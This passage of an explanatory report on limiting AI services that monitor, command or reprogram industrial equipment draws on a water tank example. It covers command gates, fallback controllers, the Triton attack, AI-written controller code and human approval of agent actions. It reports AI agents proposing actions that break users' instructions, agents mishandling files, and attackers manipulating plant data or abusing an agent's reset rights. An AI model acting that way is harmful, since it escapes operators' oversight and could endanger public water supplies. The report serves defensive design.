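A view right can also help an attacker who gains a command right somewhere else. At the utility, somebody who copied the service's data might learn the height of the rim, the alarm limits, the control rule and the hours when the town uses least water. This information alone can't move the pump, but if the same person later reached the controller through a forgotten modem, they would know which value to change and when. *PLCBench*'s agents sustained harmful conditions more often when they had richer process data.

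CISA lists process measurements, such as pressures and flows, as data worth protecting, along with engineering documents such as network diagrams. Measurements usually lose their value sooner than the documents do, but if a vendor uses them to train a model, they may remain accessible or stored statistically in the model for longer. Collecting measurements from many places in one database also helps an attacker plan a more targeted attack. The utility can use its contract with the vendor to forbid training on its data, but that won't recover data already stolen.

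False data injection depends on this kind of knowledge. Liu and colleagues suggest that an attacker could get *H* by breaking into the control centre, and an AI service that analyses the grid might well hold a copy. But keeping *H* secret may not be enough. Xiao and Weng built their false readings with a data-driven method that uses the general form of the power flow equations, which suggests that past measurements can replace some of the secret information. In the utility's case, the attacker needs hardly any secret information, since anyone could guess that the flows in two mains add up to their total.

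Exporting less data makes an attack harder to plan, but the attack only works if the attacker can alter readings or send commands. The utility should both limit what it exports and close off that access, starting with the forgotten modem. Stolen data can stay useful much longer than a stolen password, which takes minutes to change, because a tank and its control program may stay the same for 15 years.

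### Colonial Pipeline

An attacker can also stop equipment without giving false advice or having the right to command it. On 7 May 2021, Colonial Pipeline found ransomware (software that locks an organisation's files so that attackers can demand payment) on its office network. Its pipeline carried about 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast. Staff shut the pipeline down as a precaution and began to restart it on 12 May. Many filling stations in the south-east ran out of petrol. Joseph Blount, the chief executive, later told a Senate committee that the attackers had got in through an old remote-access account that needed only a password.

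At the time, US agencies reported no indication that the attackers had reached the operational network. Colonial's own staff stopped the pipeline because they wanted to contain the attack and could not be sure how far it had spread. Given what they knew, this may well have been the right decision.

The case shows that losing confidence in a computer system can have physical consequences even if nobody misuses a command right. It did not involve an AI service, so it is not evidence of how readily operators follow AI advice. But a plant that relies on an AI service could face the same choice if staff suspect that someone has tampered with the service. The utility can prepare by running the tank without the forecast for a day every few months and making sure that operators can confirm the level and flows without the office network. Operators would then have less reason to stop the pump because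 of a problem in the forecasting service.

### Is read-only access safe enough?

People who regard read-only access as safe have a reasonable case. A service without a command right can't start the pump while nobody is watching. An attacker who controls the service has to wait for somebody else to act, and people don't always follow an AI system's recommendations. At the tank, the operator also has more than two hours to notice a mistake.

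Refusing AI advice altogether would also have drawbacks. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, accuracy was 71.0% with a correct assistant, 31.5% with a wrong one, and 45.8% without an assistant. These figures imply that people do better with the assistant if it is right more than about 36% of the time. However, this calculation assumes that errors occur at random, and an attacker would time the wrong advice to do the most damage.

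Read-only access leaves all three routes to harm open, but it adds a step to each one where the utility can catch a bad value. If the service can write the setpoint, the controller acts on a bad value at its next cycle. A bad value from a service that can only advise must first get past a person or another program, and the utility can put a check there that doesn't depend on how the model behaves.

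How much protection read-only access gives depends on who or what receives the service's output. A scheduling program that sets no limits adds almost no protection, because it passes on every forecast. An operator whose only information comes from the service adds little more. Read-only access is adequate for the utility's forecast if an operator enters the setpoint, the console refuses values above 4.4 metres, and the operator can see a level gauge that doesn't depend on the historian. The same arrangement would not be adequate for a machine that can wreck itself in seconds, because an operator who followed bad advice would have no time to undo the action.

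## If an AI service must command equipment, how can its commands be limited?

Some tasks are impractical if a person has to enter every command. Suppose the utility wants to pump more water when electricity is cheap, and the price changes every five minutes. An operator would have to enter 288 pump speeds a day. The utility could instead give an AI service the right to command the pump and put a command gate between them. A command gate is a simple component outside the service that checks each command against fixed limits before it reaches the equipment.

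Training the service to respect the limits is not enough. Many AI controllers use reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and comes to prefer those that score well. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) warns that standard versions of this method don't guarantee a controller will stay within its limits during or after training. Many safer versions keep to the limits only on average, but process plants typically need the limits to hold at every moment.

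### The checks in a command gate

A gate is useful only if the service can't go around it. The controller should accept the service's commands only through the gate, and the service should have no login to the controller. The service sends the gate a request, such as "inlet pump, 120 cubic metres an hour", and the gate writes the value itself. The utility's rules might look like this:

| Check | Rule | Example of a refused request |
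|---|---|---|
| Permitted equipment | Inlet pump only | Start a booster pump |
| Value range | 0 to 180 cubic metres an hour | 1,800, from a misplaced decimal point |
| Rate of change | A rise of at most 30 in any five minutes | A jump from 60 to 180 |
| Operating mode | Automatic mode only | Any command during a repair |
| Expiry | Request less than a minute old; effect lasts ten minutes | A copy of yesterday's command |
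| Withdrawal | Operator's switch is on | Any command after the operator turns it off |

The rate limit covers a period of time because a limit on each command would not prevent many increases in quick succession. If each command could raise the pump's speed by 30, six commands in one second would take it from rest to full speed. Under the five-minute rule, the same change takes at least 25 minutes, which gives operators time to notice it.

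A physical switch on the pump's panel should set the operating mode. If the service could change the mode, it could put the pump back into automatic mode while a technician was working on it.

An expiry time limits how long a command stays in force after conditions change. Suppose the service sets the pump to 150 at midnight and then loses its connection, while the town draws 60. Without an expiry time, the level rises 90 centimetres an hour until the tank overflows. If the command lapses after ten minutes, the water rises only 15 centimetres before the ordinary control rule takes over. The gate should return control to that rule rather than stop the pump, because stopping it would let a broken connection empty the tank.

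The operator's switch acts on the gate, so it works even if an attacker controls the service. It should also work without the office network or a login server.

A gate can refuse a bad request or reduce it to the nearest permitted value. Refusal is better for a request of 1,800, which suggests that something is wrong with the service. Reducing the value makes more sense when the request is reasonable but slightly too high for current conditions. The gate should record every refusal and reduction, and alert an operator if they happen repeatedly.

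A gate only compares numbers, so engineers can establish what it will do. The protection disappears if the service can change the gate's limits, so the gate should accept no changes from the service.

### A limit that tightens as the tank fills

A fixed range allows a pump speed of 180 whether the tank is nearly empty or nearly full. A better limit depends on the level. Suppose the utility wants to keep the water below 4.8 metres, which is 20 centimetres under the rim. If *L* is the level in metres, the remaining margin is

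h = 4.8 − L.

The gate lets this margin shrink, but more and more slowly as it gets smaller:

dh/dt ≥ −αh.

Here dh/dt is the rate at which the margin changes, and the engineer chooses α. With α = 1 per hour, a margin of 30 centimetres may shrink at no more than 30 centimetres an hour, and a margin of 10 centimetres at no more than 10. If the margin starts above zero, the rule keeps it at or above h(0)e^(−αt) after *t* hours, so it never reaches zero. Engineers call a function used this way a control barrier function.

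The gate needs this rule as a limit on the pump. The level changes by the inflow minus the outflow, divided by the tank's area *A*, and the margin changes by the same amount in the opposite direction:

dh/dt = −(inflow − outflow) / A.

Putting this into the rule and rearranging gives

inflow ≤ outflow + Aα(4.8 − L).

With an area of 100 square metres, α = 1 per hour and an outflow of 60 cubic metres an hour, the limits are:

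| Level (metres) | Highest inflow the rule allows (cubic metres an hour) |
|---|---|
| 3.0 | 240, so the pump's own maximum of 180 applies |
| 3.6 | 180 |
| 4.0 | 140 |
| 4.5 | 90 |
| 4.8 | 60 |

Suppose the level is 4.5 metres, the town is drawing 150 and the pump is running at 180, which the rule allows. The town's draw then drops to 60, but the service keeps requesting 180. The gate cuts the request to 60 + 100 × 1 × (4.8 − 4.5) = 90. Without the gate, the level would rise 1.2 metres an hour and the tank would overflow in 25 minutes. With the gate, the level starts to rise at 30 centimetres an hour, and after an hour it is still below 4.7 metres. The rate-of-change check restricts only increases so that it doesn't block sudden cuts like this one.

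A higher α gives the service more freedom but makes the gate act later. With α = 3, the gate would start restricting the pump at 4.4 metres instead of 3.6. The 20 centimetres above the limit are also needed because the outflow can change between checks. If the gate checks every five minutes and the town stops drawing water just after a check at 4.8 metres, the level rises another 5 centimetres before the next check.

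### When the gate has false readings

A false reading can make the calculated limit too high. Suppose the true level is 4.5 metres but the sensor reads 3.5. The limit becomes 60 + 100 × 1.3 = 190, so the request for 180 passes and the tank overflows in 25 minutes. A false outflow reading can also raise the limit. If the outflow meter reads 150 when the town draws 60, the limit at 4.5 metres is 180, and the request passes again.

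The gate therefore needs a level measurement that doesn't come through the AI service, the historian or the sensor that the controller uses. With two level sensors, the gate can use the higher reading to prevent an overflow and the lower one to prevent the tank from running dry. If the readings differ by more than, say, 10 centimetres, the gate can stop accepting the service's commands and alert the operator. False data injection can still make both sensors report the same wrong level, so they should have separate accounts and sit in separate zones.

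The gate could also work without the outflow meter by treating the town's draw as zero. This is safe but wastes storage. If the town actually draws 60, the level could not settle above 4.2 metres, because the limit at that level is 100 × 0.6 = 60. The utility would be unable to use 60 cubic metres of its tank.

### Harmful combinations and sequences

Two commands can each be within range and still cause harm together. Suppose the service also commands the chlorine doser, which may add 0 to 400 grams an hour to the water on its way to the tank. At a flow of 180 cubic metres an hour, 360 grams of chlorine makes 2 milligrams per litre. If the service cuts the flow to 30 and leaves the doser alone, the concentration rises to 12. If the utility wants at most 4 milligrams per litre, the gate needs a joint limit:

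chlorine in grams an hour ≤ 4 × flow in cubic metres an hour.

At a flow of 30, this allows 120 grams, so the service has to lower the dose before it lowers the flow. A gate that handles only the pump or only the doser could not apply this limit. If different AI services command the pump and the doser, their commands should therefore go through the same gate, or each gate should receive the other's values.

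Commands that are harmless individually can cause harm in sequence. Starting an electric motor sends a surge of current through it and heats it, so makers often limit the number of starts an hour. Under the utility's rules, the service could start the pump at 30, stop it at once, and repeat this every five minutes, or 12 times an hour. If the maker allows only 4 starts an hour, the service can overheat the motor even though the rules permit every command.

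The gate can count starts, but nobody can write a rule for every harmful sequence. With ten permitted commands, there are a million possible sequences of six. The limit on the tank's level avoids this problem because it depends only on how full the tank is now, not on which commands came before. But it protects only the level, and the motor's temperature would need its own limit. Finding every quantity that needs a limit is hard. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) notes that safety limits in process control are often implicit or change over time, so a plant may have no complete list of them.

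### The Simplex design

The gate leaves the AI service in charge and restricts its commands one by one. The Simplex design, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, instead uses a switch to select between a complex controller that performs well but that nobody can fully verify and a simple controller that engineers have verified. When the plant gets close to danger, the switch takes control away from the complex controller and gives it to the simple one. Runtime assurance is the general name for this kind of monitoring and takeover while a system is running.

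At the utility, the AI service would be the complex controller, and the ordinary control rule, with its setpoint of 3 metres, would be the simple one. The switch has to hand over control while the simple controller can still recover. If the switch checks the level every five minutes, the water could rise 15 centimetres between checks with the pump at full speed and nobody drawing water. If the pump then takes two minutes to slow to a stop, the water rises about 3 centimetres more. To keep the level below 4.8 metres, the switch must therefore hand over at 4.62 metres or lower.

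Running dry is harder to prevent, because the simple controller can't pump more than 180. Suppose the town can draw 240 for two hours on a summer morning. Even if the controller pumps at full speed, the level falls 1.2 metres. If the utility wants at least 1 metre in reserve, the simple controller has to take over before the peak, with at least 2.2 metres in the tank. An AI service that let the level drift down to 1.5 metres overnight might break no limit at the time, but no controller could then keep the level above 1 metre through the peak.

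The simple controller is a safe fallback only if it is independent of the complex one. If both run on the same computer, an attacker who takes over the AI service may be able to alter the control rule too. If both rely on the same frozen sensor, switching between them won't help.

Assessing an AI controller before it runs can remove some of the risk. *DEPLOY-RL* (2026) is a method for deciding whether to deploy a trained controller. It searches for conditions in which the controller fails, concentrating on those that could change the decision, and calculates a cautious estimate of the risk. The result is a decision to deploy, abstain or reject, with a conventional controller as the fallback. The reasoning is that deploying a bad controller can cause a safety violation, while abstaining only forgoes an improvement.

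The method's statistical guarantee covers only a specified range of operating stresses. An attacker can create conditions outside that range, and CISA warns that AI models of a plant can drift over time. A controller that passed such a test would therefore still need the gate and the switch.

### The independent safety system

A safety system should work even if the service, the gate and the controller have all failed. The utility could fit a float switch at 4.9 metres and wire it to a relay in the pump's power supply. This system would have its own sensor and no network connection. With the pump at full speed and no outflow, the water takes 3 minutes 20 seconds to rise from 4.9 metres to the rim, which is enough time for a pump that stops in two minutes.

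The relay is set to act at a higher level than the gate because each time it cuts the power, someone has to find the cause and restart the pump. If both acted at the same level, the relay would trip in situations that the gate could handle without cutting the power. But protection that acts at too high a level is useless, as with the single tank in *PLCBench*.

Stopping the equipment isn't always safe. Cutting the pump's power prevents an overflow, but the tank then begins to empty, and stopping the chlorine doser may send untreated water to the town. Reaching a safe state may therefore require a second action, such as closing the outlet valve when the doser stops.

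Attackers can also target the safety system. In 2017, intruders at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia installed malware called Triton on the plant's safety controllers. *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?* (Hinton, 2026) cites a 2026 survey by the SANS Institute, a security training company, in which 13% of reported incidents in industrial control systems affected safety, a share that had nearly doubled. CISA lists bypassed safety processes among the significant risks of bringing AI into a plant. An AI service should therefore have no right to command or configure the safety system, not even to silence a trip that looks like a false alarm.

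### AI systems that already command equipment

Google gave an AI system direct control of the cooling in several of its data centres in 2018. An earlier version had made recommendations since 2016, but operators found that carrying them out took too much effort. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the later version. Every five minutes, the system collected readings from thousands of sensors, predicted how different actions would affect energy use, and chose the most efficient actions that met its safety constraints. The data centre's local control system checked those actions against its own constraints before carrying them out.

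This local check is a command gate, and the design also had a fallback much like Simplex. If the AI system broke a safety constraint, control passed automatically and smoothly to a neutral state. Operators could switch from AI control to the site's conventional rules at any time. The AI system also discarded low-confidence actions. This filter protects against accidental errors but not against an attacker, who could alter the confidence estimates along with the actions.

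Google reported average energy savings of about 30% compared with past performance, up from 12% at launch nine months earlier. It had deliberately kept the system within a narrow operating range and accepted smaller savings. The result is good evidence that a gated AI controller can still be worth having, but the figures are Google's own, and Google designed both the AI and the buildings it controlled.

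Gao later co-founded Phaidra, which sells AI control for industrial plants and describes similar safeguards. Its system keeps the AI's setpoints within allowed ranges, uses a "heartbeat" to detect lost connections, and checks for stale data, outliers and drifting sensors. Operators can also override it manually. A vendor's description is better evidence of which safeguards designers consider necessary than of how well they work.

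Independent researchers have tried this at a smaller scale. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) draws on a real deployment at the ETA Research Factory, a test site with safety constraints representative of industry. The study covers one energy system. According to the paper, factories that have to meet production targets will probably face further technical, organisational and economic difficulties.

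### An AI agent that resets equipment to stop an attack

An AI service can also use command rights to defend a plant. In *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems* (2026), Le and Stadler of KTH, a Swedish university, trained an agent to respond to an intruder without waiting for a person. They built a software copy of a small divided network, with two operator consoles, an engineering workstation, two controllers and two simulated water tanks. The intruder started in the office network and tried to reach the tanks.

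Every 30 seconds, the agent received six counts of network traffic and chose one of four kinds of action. It could do nothing, reset one of the three computers, reset one of the two tank processes, or reset everything. A reset rebooted the target and gave it a new network address and login credentials, which removed the intruder's access.

The agent learned to minimise a total cost. These are the main charges for each 30-second period:

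| Condition or action | Cost |
|---|---|
| Intruder has broken into a computer | 1.5 |
| Intruder has also learned how that computer controls the tanks | 3.5 |
| Intruder has corrupted a tank process | 10 |
| Agent resets a computer | 2 |
| Agent resets a tank process | 3 |
| Agent resets everything | 12 |

The researchers recorded 40,000 periods of traffic, about 14 days' worth, and used them to train the agent in a faster simulation. They then tested it in the software copy against three kinds of intruder, with 20 runs of 50 minutes for each. The best version continually updated 500 estimates of how far the intruder had got. It performed nearly as well as an ideal agent that could observe the intruder directly.

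That result depends on knowing in advance how the attacker behaves, because the agent in *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* (Pogorelec, 2026) uses a model of that behavior to update its guesses. The paper does not test whether the agent works on other networks or against other types of attack.

Le and Stadler also acknowledge that their work does not yet consider operational safety. In their model, a tank process is either working or corrupted, and resetting it carries a penalty of 3 at any water level. In a real plant, the same reset could be harmless when the tank is half full and serious when it is nearly empty.

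An attacker could also exploit the agent's right to reset equipment. Suppose the utility installs a similar agent, and resetting the tank controller stops the pump for five minutes. With the town drawing 90 cubic metres an hour, one reset lowers the level by 7.5 centimetres. But if an intruder with no command right can generate traffic that looks like an attack, the agent might reset the controller repeatedly, keeping the pump off until the tank runs dry.

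A command gate could allow at most one reset an hour, and only when both level sensors read between 2 and 4 metres. It could also require an operator's approval to reset everything at once. The agent also needs the right to change configurations, because each reset changes credentials and addresses. The utility could avoid granting that right by allowing the agent only to cut the link to the office network, which the plant can run without.

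*Adaptive Dynamic Security for Operational Technology Against AI-Powered Attacks* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes an automated defence in which a learning agent adjusts monitoring, access and network divisions, and a safety layer above the agent restricts it to safe changes. Ghanem warns that techniques common in offices, such as changing network addresses (which the KTH agent does at every reset) and isolating machines automatically, can break assumptions that a plant's safety relies on.

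### Is direct command worth the risk?

Speed is a serious argument for automated defence. *State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (Christopher, 2025), a SANS survey, reports that organisations detected 27% of incidents within six hours and contained 25% within six hours of detecting them. Booz Allen's AI models needed 16 minutes to cross its test network. The survey's times are rough, since only 22% of its 330 respondents reported an incident, but detection doesn't seem to be getting faster. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) reports that organisations detected 41% of incidents within a day in 2026, down from about half.

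Supporters of AI control argue that, for routine control, an AI system held to an operator's limits is no riskier than the operator. IIoT World reports that Andrew Waycott of TwinThread, an industrial AI company, asked at a 2026 trade fair why a model shouldn't make the same change as a trusted operator under the same guardrails.

Guardrails designed for a human operator may not be enough for an AI service. An operator who adjusts a machine once an hour makes 24 changes a day, while a service that acts every five minutes makes 288, so it can try far more combinations and sequences. An operator may also notice a strange noise or a colleague beside the machine, which numerical limits don't account for. If one vendor's service runs 50 plants, one compromise could affect all of them at once. The same guardrails are adequate for a service only if they are strict enough to be safe without an operator's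 judgement.

Other vendors keep AI out of the control loop. Emerson's *What Is AI‑Assisted Operation in Power Plants?* describes AI as a layer beside the control system that supports operators but does not directly control the process. This design avoids most of the risks of direct command but gives up the continuous adjustments that produced Google's savings.

Letting an AI service command equipment directly is easiest to justify when the process is slow, the gate can measure everything that matters, and the safety system can stop the worst outcome. The utility's pump could meet those conditions. The chlorine doser is a weaker candidate because a wrong dose may reach people before anyone measures it. For automated defence, cutting an outside connection is a better first step than rebooting a controller because it is easier to undo and leaves the process running.

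### Can staff run the plant without the AI?

A right to withdraw the AI's commands is useful only if the plant can manage without them. *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* (OT Cyber Coalition, November 2026), an industry group's report, recommends both AI-enabled defences for plants and more resilience when systems fail. The coalition cites a SANS finding that only 15% of respondents could fully sustain manual operations for more than 48 hours (reported in The IT Nerd, 2026, *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*).

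The figure matches the SANS survey of 696 practitioners, published a week earlier. Another 34% of respondents said they were partially capable and 40% did not know, so the result does not mean that 85% of plants would fail. The answers are also respondents' own estimates, and seven security vendors sponsored the survey.

As Zorz reports, SANS asked about safe production without any centralised control, which is harder than losing an AI service. If the utility withdraws the AI's command right, the controllers and console still work, and the ordinary rule holds the tank at 3 metres. Staff need to operate the equipment manually only if they can no longer trust the controllers or the console, as happened at some of the water utilities attacked in July 2026.

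Water utilities may be better prepared than the 15% figure suggests. In a survey of the water sector, SANS found that 61% of facilities had confirmed through testing that they could run manually without their usual operator consoles. That finding doesn't specify 48 hours, so some of these facilities may be able to run manually for an afternoon but not for two days.

The longer the utility runs its tank by hand, the more shifts it must staff. With pumping at full speed and no outflow, the water rises from 3 metres to 4.8 in an hour, so someone should read the gauge at least every half hour. Over 48 hours, that means 96 readings and six eight-hour shifts. If the treatment building and the booster station also need someone on site, the utility has to fill 18 shifts. Small teams would struggle to do so, and 68% of respondents to the 2026 survey said that losing one or two key people would delay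 their response or put it at severe risk.

Executives are more optimistic than practitioners. In a separate SANS survey, every security leader who answered expected production to continue if the company's office IT were fully compromised. The difference is partly due to the questions, since an office compromise need not disable a plant's controls. SANS also does not say how many leaders answered. Still, leaders reported that only 58% of their incident drills required plant managers and front-line staff to attend.

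According to Hinton, only 29% of organisations test their plans at least once a year, and 16% have never formally tested them. The utility could start with the easier test, turning off the AI's right to command the pump during a normal working day. Operators would check that the pump moves smoothly to the ordinary rule. If the service had let the level fall to 2.4 metres, the rule would immediately require full speed, so the handover should raise the speed gradually. In a second drill, the utility would also switch off the console and have staff run the pump from its own panel for a full shift.

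## Who should be able to change a controller and put the change into effect?

The command gate, the alarms and the ordinary control rule restrain an AI service only while nobody alters them. Someone with the right to configure the utility's equipment could alter all three, and the operators might keep trusting them.

### Why an edit can do more than a command

The tank's control rule sets the pump to 90 + 180 × (setpoint − level). If somebody changes the plus sign to a minus, every later setpoint change has the opposite effect. Nothing looks wrong while the water is at its 3-metre target, because the pump still runs at 90. But if the level drifts above the target, the pump speeds up instead of slowing down. An operator who notices this and lowers the setpoint to 2.5 metres, which would normally stop the pump, drives it to 180.

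An edit to the command gate is harder to notice. If somebody raises the gate's ceiling from 4.8 metres to 5.8, the gate allows an inflow of 150 cubic metres an hour when the level is 4.9 metres and the town is drawing 60. The tank overflows, and the gate's log contains no refusals.

Edits also last longer than commands, because a bad line in a control program stays until someone finds it, while the next command replaces a bad setpoint. Not every configuration right is this powerful. Renaming a report is harmless, and no edit over the network can affect a float switch wired straight to the pump's power supply. Rights over the safety system, the gate, the access rules and the control programs need the tightest control.

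### Triton and the key switch

The 2017 Triton attack on a petrochemical plant's safety controllers is the best-known abuse of the right to configure a controller. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) describes intruders who crossed the plant's office and control networks, reached the safety system and installed malware there in June and again in August. The US government attributes the malware to a Russian state research institute.

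Safety controllers don't run the process, so altering one does not by itself cause an accident. ICS-CERT's *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2017), a US government analysis of the malware under another name, makes this point and warns that the danger comes from combining the malware with an attack on the process itself. In a combined attack, the plant would have become unsafe with nothing to shut it down.

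That did not happen, largely because the malware had bugs. Several safety controllers detected an anomaly and automatically put the plant into a safe state, and the investigation of that shutdown uncovered the intruders. The controllers' fail-safe behavior helped, but plant operators can't rely on attackers making mistakes.

A physical key on the front of the controller could have stopped the installation. The controller accepts a new program when the key is at PROGRAM, but not when it is at RUN or REMOTE. ICS-CERT's *Schneider Electric Triconex Tricon (Update B)* (2018) confirms that the malware needed the key at PROGRAM. Schneider, the manufacturer, said the attack would have failed if the plant had left the key in the recommended position, according to Dark Reading's *Schneider Electric Offers Additional Details on Triton Malware*.

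The physical key in effect gives its holder the right to release changes to the controller. Turning it to PROGRAM lets a waiting change through, but leaving it there releases every future change in advance, including an intruder's. If a plant reprograms its safety controller once a month, takes an hour each time, and turns the key back promptly, the controller accepts changes for 12 hours a year, or about 0.14% of the time.

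An intruder could still wait for one of those hours, because the key doesn't limit which program can be loaded. ICS-CERT therefore doesn't regard the switch as a complete solution, and notes that some plants have to reprogram their safety systems fairly often. Turning the key back also doesn't remove a bad program that is already loaded.

The FBI recommends formal procedures for changing the key's position, regular audits of the physical keys, and an alarm on the operators' screens whenever the switch is at PROGRAM. The alarm matters most where one engineer has both the key and the programming laptop, since it alerts someone else that the controller can be changed.

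### An AI-written program, from draft to rollback

Suppose electricity is cheap from midnight to 5 a.m., and an engineer at the utility asks an AI service for a control program that raises the tank's setpoint from 3 metres to 4 during those hours. The utility could divide the work like this:

| Step | Who acts | Right used |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | AI service | View, over the current program and past readings; it can save only to a drafts folder |
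| Submission | First engineer | Configuration, held |
| Simulation | Test computer with no link to the plant | None over the plant |
| Review and signature | Second engineer | View; the signature is a condition of release |
| Release | Operator, who also keeps the mode key | Release |
| Installation | First engineer | Configuration, for this one file |
| Rollback | Operator | Release, for the previous signed version only |

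The first draft does well in a simulation of an ordinary night. With the town drawing 60 cubic metres an hour, the water settles at about 4.17 metres, 83 centimetres below the rim. Then the testers freeze the simulated level reading at 3.4 metres. The program runs the pump at full speed, and the tank overflows after 1 hour 20 minutes.

The AI service adds a check that stops the pump and raises an alarm if the level reading has not changed for ten minutes while the pump runs at full speed. The new draft passes the frozen-sensor test but fails on a busy morning, when the town draws 180 and the pump matches it. The level stays at 2.5 metres even though the sensor is working, so the check stops the pump, and the tank runs dry in 1 hour 23 minutes. Engineers who repeated only the test that had failed would have installed this draft. A third draft compares two level sensors instead, and it has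 to pass every test from the beginning.

*SemaPLC* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for writing controller code. The system stores each check result with a hash of the source file, a short fingerprint that changes if anybody alters the file. Any edit cancels all earlier results, so nobody relies on the AI's judgment of which tests its edit affects.

Before installing a change, the utility should find out whether it can undo it. CISA advises making a full backup immediately before and after any change, and warns that some industrial devices offer only partial backups or none. Backups should include the control program, the list of inputs and outputs, and the controller's starting values. Restoring them may require the manufacturer's licensed software, so the utility should keep that software on site.

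Operators should be able to roll a controller back only to the last signed version. This lets them quickly undo a bad change, while restoring an older version still requires the full procedure. If operators could restore any old version, someone who stole an operator's login could bring back one with a known flaw.

### How good is AI-written controller code?

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *PLCWorld*, tested programs by running them against simulated machinery. The benchmark has 100 tasks in moving equipment and handling materials, each run under several conditions, for 473 cases in all. GPT-5.5, working without tools or a second attempt, did well until separate jobs had to share equipment:

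| Kind of task | Cases in which GPT-5.5's program succeeded |
|---|---|
| One function | 83.96% |
| Several functions of one job | 84.09% |
| Independent jobs sharing equipment | 24.51% |

In one typical fault, the program closes a gripper, waits a fixed time and raises the lift. If the gripper closes too slowly, the lift goes up without the workpiece. The commands are in the right order, so reading the code might not reveal the problem. Among cases whose programs had passed a basic check of format and connections, 37.33% still failed the task or broke a safety rule.

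The utility's one-pump program is closer to the benchmark's easy tasks, while one that coordinated the pump, the chlorine doser and the filter valve could be closer to the hard ones. But the benchmark contains no water systems, and nobody has compared its simulated machines with real ones.

Code can compile (translate without errors into a form the controller can run) and still behave wrongly. *Compilation Is Not Correctness* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-written programs with reference programs after every scan, one pass of the controller's repeating cycle. Across eight models and four methods of generating code, 83.99% of programs compiled and 72.07% behaved correctly throughout. When the models wrote code directly, the success rate was 87.17% for tasks whose reference program had at most 20 lines and 48.61% for those with more than 80.

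Some errors lasted only a scan or two, and comparing only the final outputs missed 98 of the faults in a sample of 157 faulty programs. A tester who checked the simulated tank only at the end of the night could also miss a pump that had briefly switched on and off.

Better methods raise success rates. Having a model write five programs, repair compilation errors and use its own tests to choose among the results raised the rate from 74.63% to 83.31%. On a different set of tasks, Tu and colleagues' system averaged 72.6% across seven models, against 63.9% for the best older method. Newer models will probably score higher, but a better model doesn't close the gaps in verification. The formal checker, which tries to prove that a program has a required property, was inconclusive on all 174 properties in programs with timers. The utility's second draft, with its ten-minute check, also used a timer.

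The tests can be wrong too. Control engineers audited the 117 tasks in one of the benchmarks that Tu and colleagues used and found defects in the answer checks of 43. When Chen and colleagues rebuilt the *SemaPLC* system with an older model, GPT-4o, the system's own checks accepted 75 programs, but 6 of them failed the independent comparison.

AI-written code can still be useful. KUKA, a robot manufacturer, uses the system internally, and its project reports show 45% less development time on average. KUKA staff helped write the paper, so the figure is the company's own. Engineers there still lead commissioning, the final tests on the real equipment. This suggests that an AI service can save the utility much of the drafting time, provided some of the time saved goes into tests.

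### What the approver has to see

A request to approve "Update tank program, version 3" gives the approver no basis for judging the change. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, measured how much the contents of a request matter. Each of 80 volunteers decided whether to approve 12 actions proposed by an AI agent, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one example, the user had allowed the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent asked to send a file it had built earlier from the raw invoices.

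| What the approver saw | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

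Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The gain from rearranging those facts is uncertain. The adjusted improvement was 7.9 points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point improvement to a 3.8-point worsening. Even with the best version, the volunteers let through almost a quarter of the unsafe actions. They were not control engineers, and none of the tasks involved a plant.

For the cheap-electricity program, the operator should see the original request, the lines that differ from the current program, and the physical effect: the usual night level rises from 3.17 metres to 4.17, leaving 83 centimetres below the rim. The operator should also see a list of what the tests didn't cover. A multi-disciplinary review of the kind CISA recommends adds questions that reviewers can't answer from the code, such as whether the change affects a safety system, how it affects maintenance,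 and whether it needs an outage.

The approval then has to apply only to that change. If the operator approves a file name, somebody can replace the file before installation. The approval should contain the program's hash, the target controller, the version being replaced and an expiry time. If the approval has expired or any other detail no longer matches, the controller or its programming software should refuse the installation and the approval should lapse.

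Requests that bundle several changes cause a similar problem. In a fictional case from the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance, an insider asks an update agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent installs the patch and deletes the logs. Separate requests would have let an approver accept the patch and question the deletion.

### Fatigue and hurried consent

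People approve less carefully when they have to approve often. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when they were short of time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of AI agents mishandling files and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of the reports, people had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt hadn't included enough information, for example because it named a script without describing what it would do.

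*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) found in an experiment that people approved 96 of 238 actions (40.3%) that went beyond the agent's task.

These results are a strong argument against asking an operator to approve each of an AI service's 288 pump commands a day. They are a weaker argument against requiring approval for changes to control programs, which the utility might make only a few times a month. A person can review that few changes carefully, and the utility should keep trivial requests out of the same queue so that this remains possible.

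*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes several remedies, including deliberate friction, rotating people between tasks, regular practice without AI and software that flags low-quality approvals. At the utility, friction could mean requiring the operator to type in the highest level the tank will reach under the new program, which they can't do without reading the request. The utility could also occasionally add an unsigned program with a known fault to the queue to test whether reviewers catch it. If they missed it, the missing signature would still keep the program from reaching the controller.

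### Two reviewers, and whether one can be an AI

Suppose each reviewer misses 10% of bad changes. If the two judge independently, both miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. But suppose the second reviewer copies the first half the time and judges independently otherwise. They then miss

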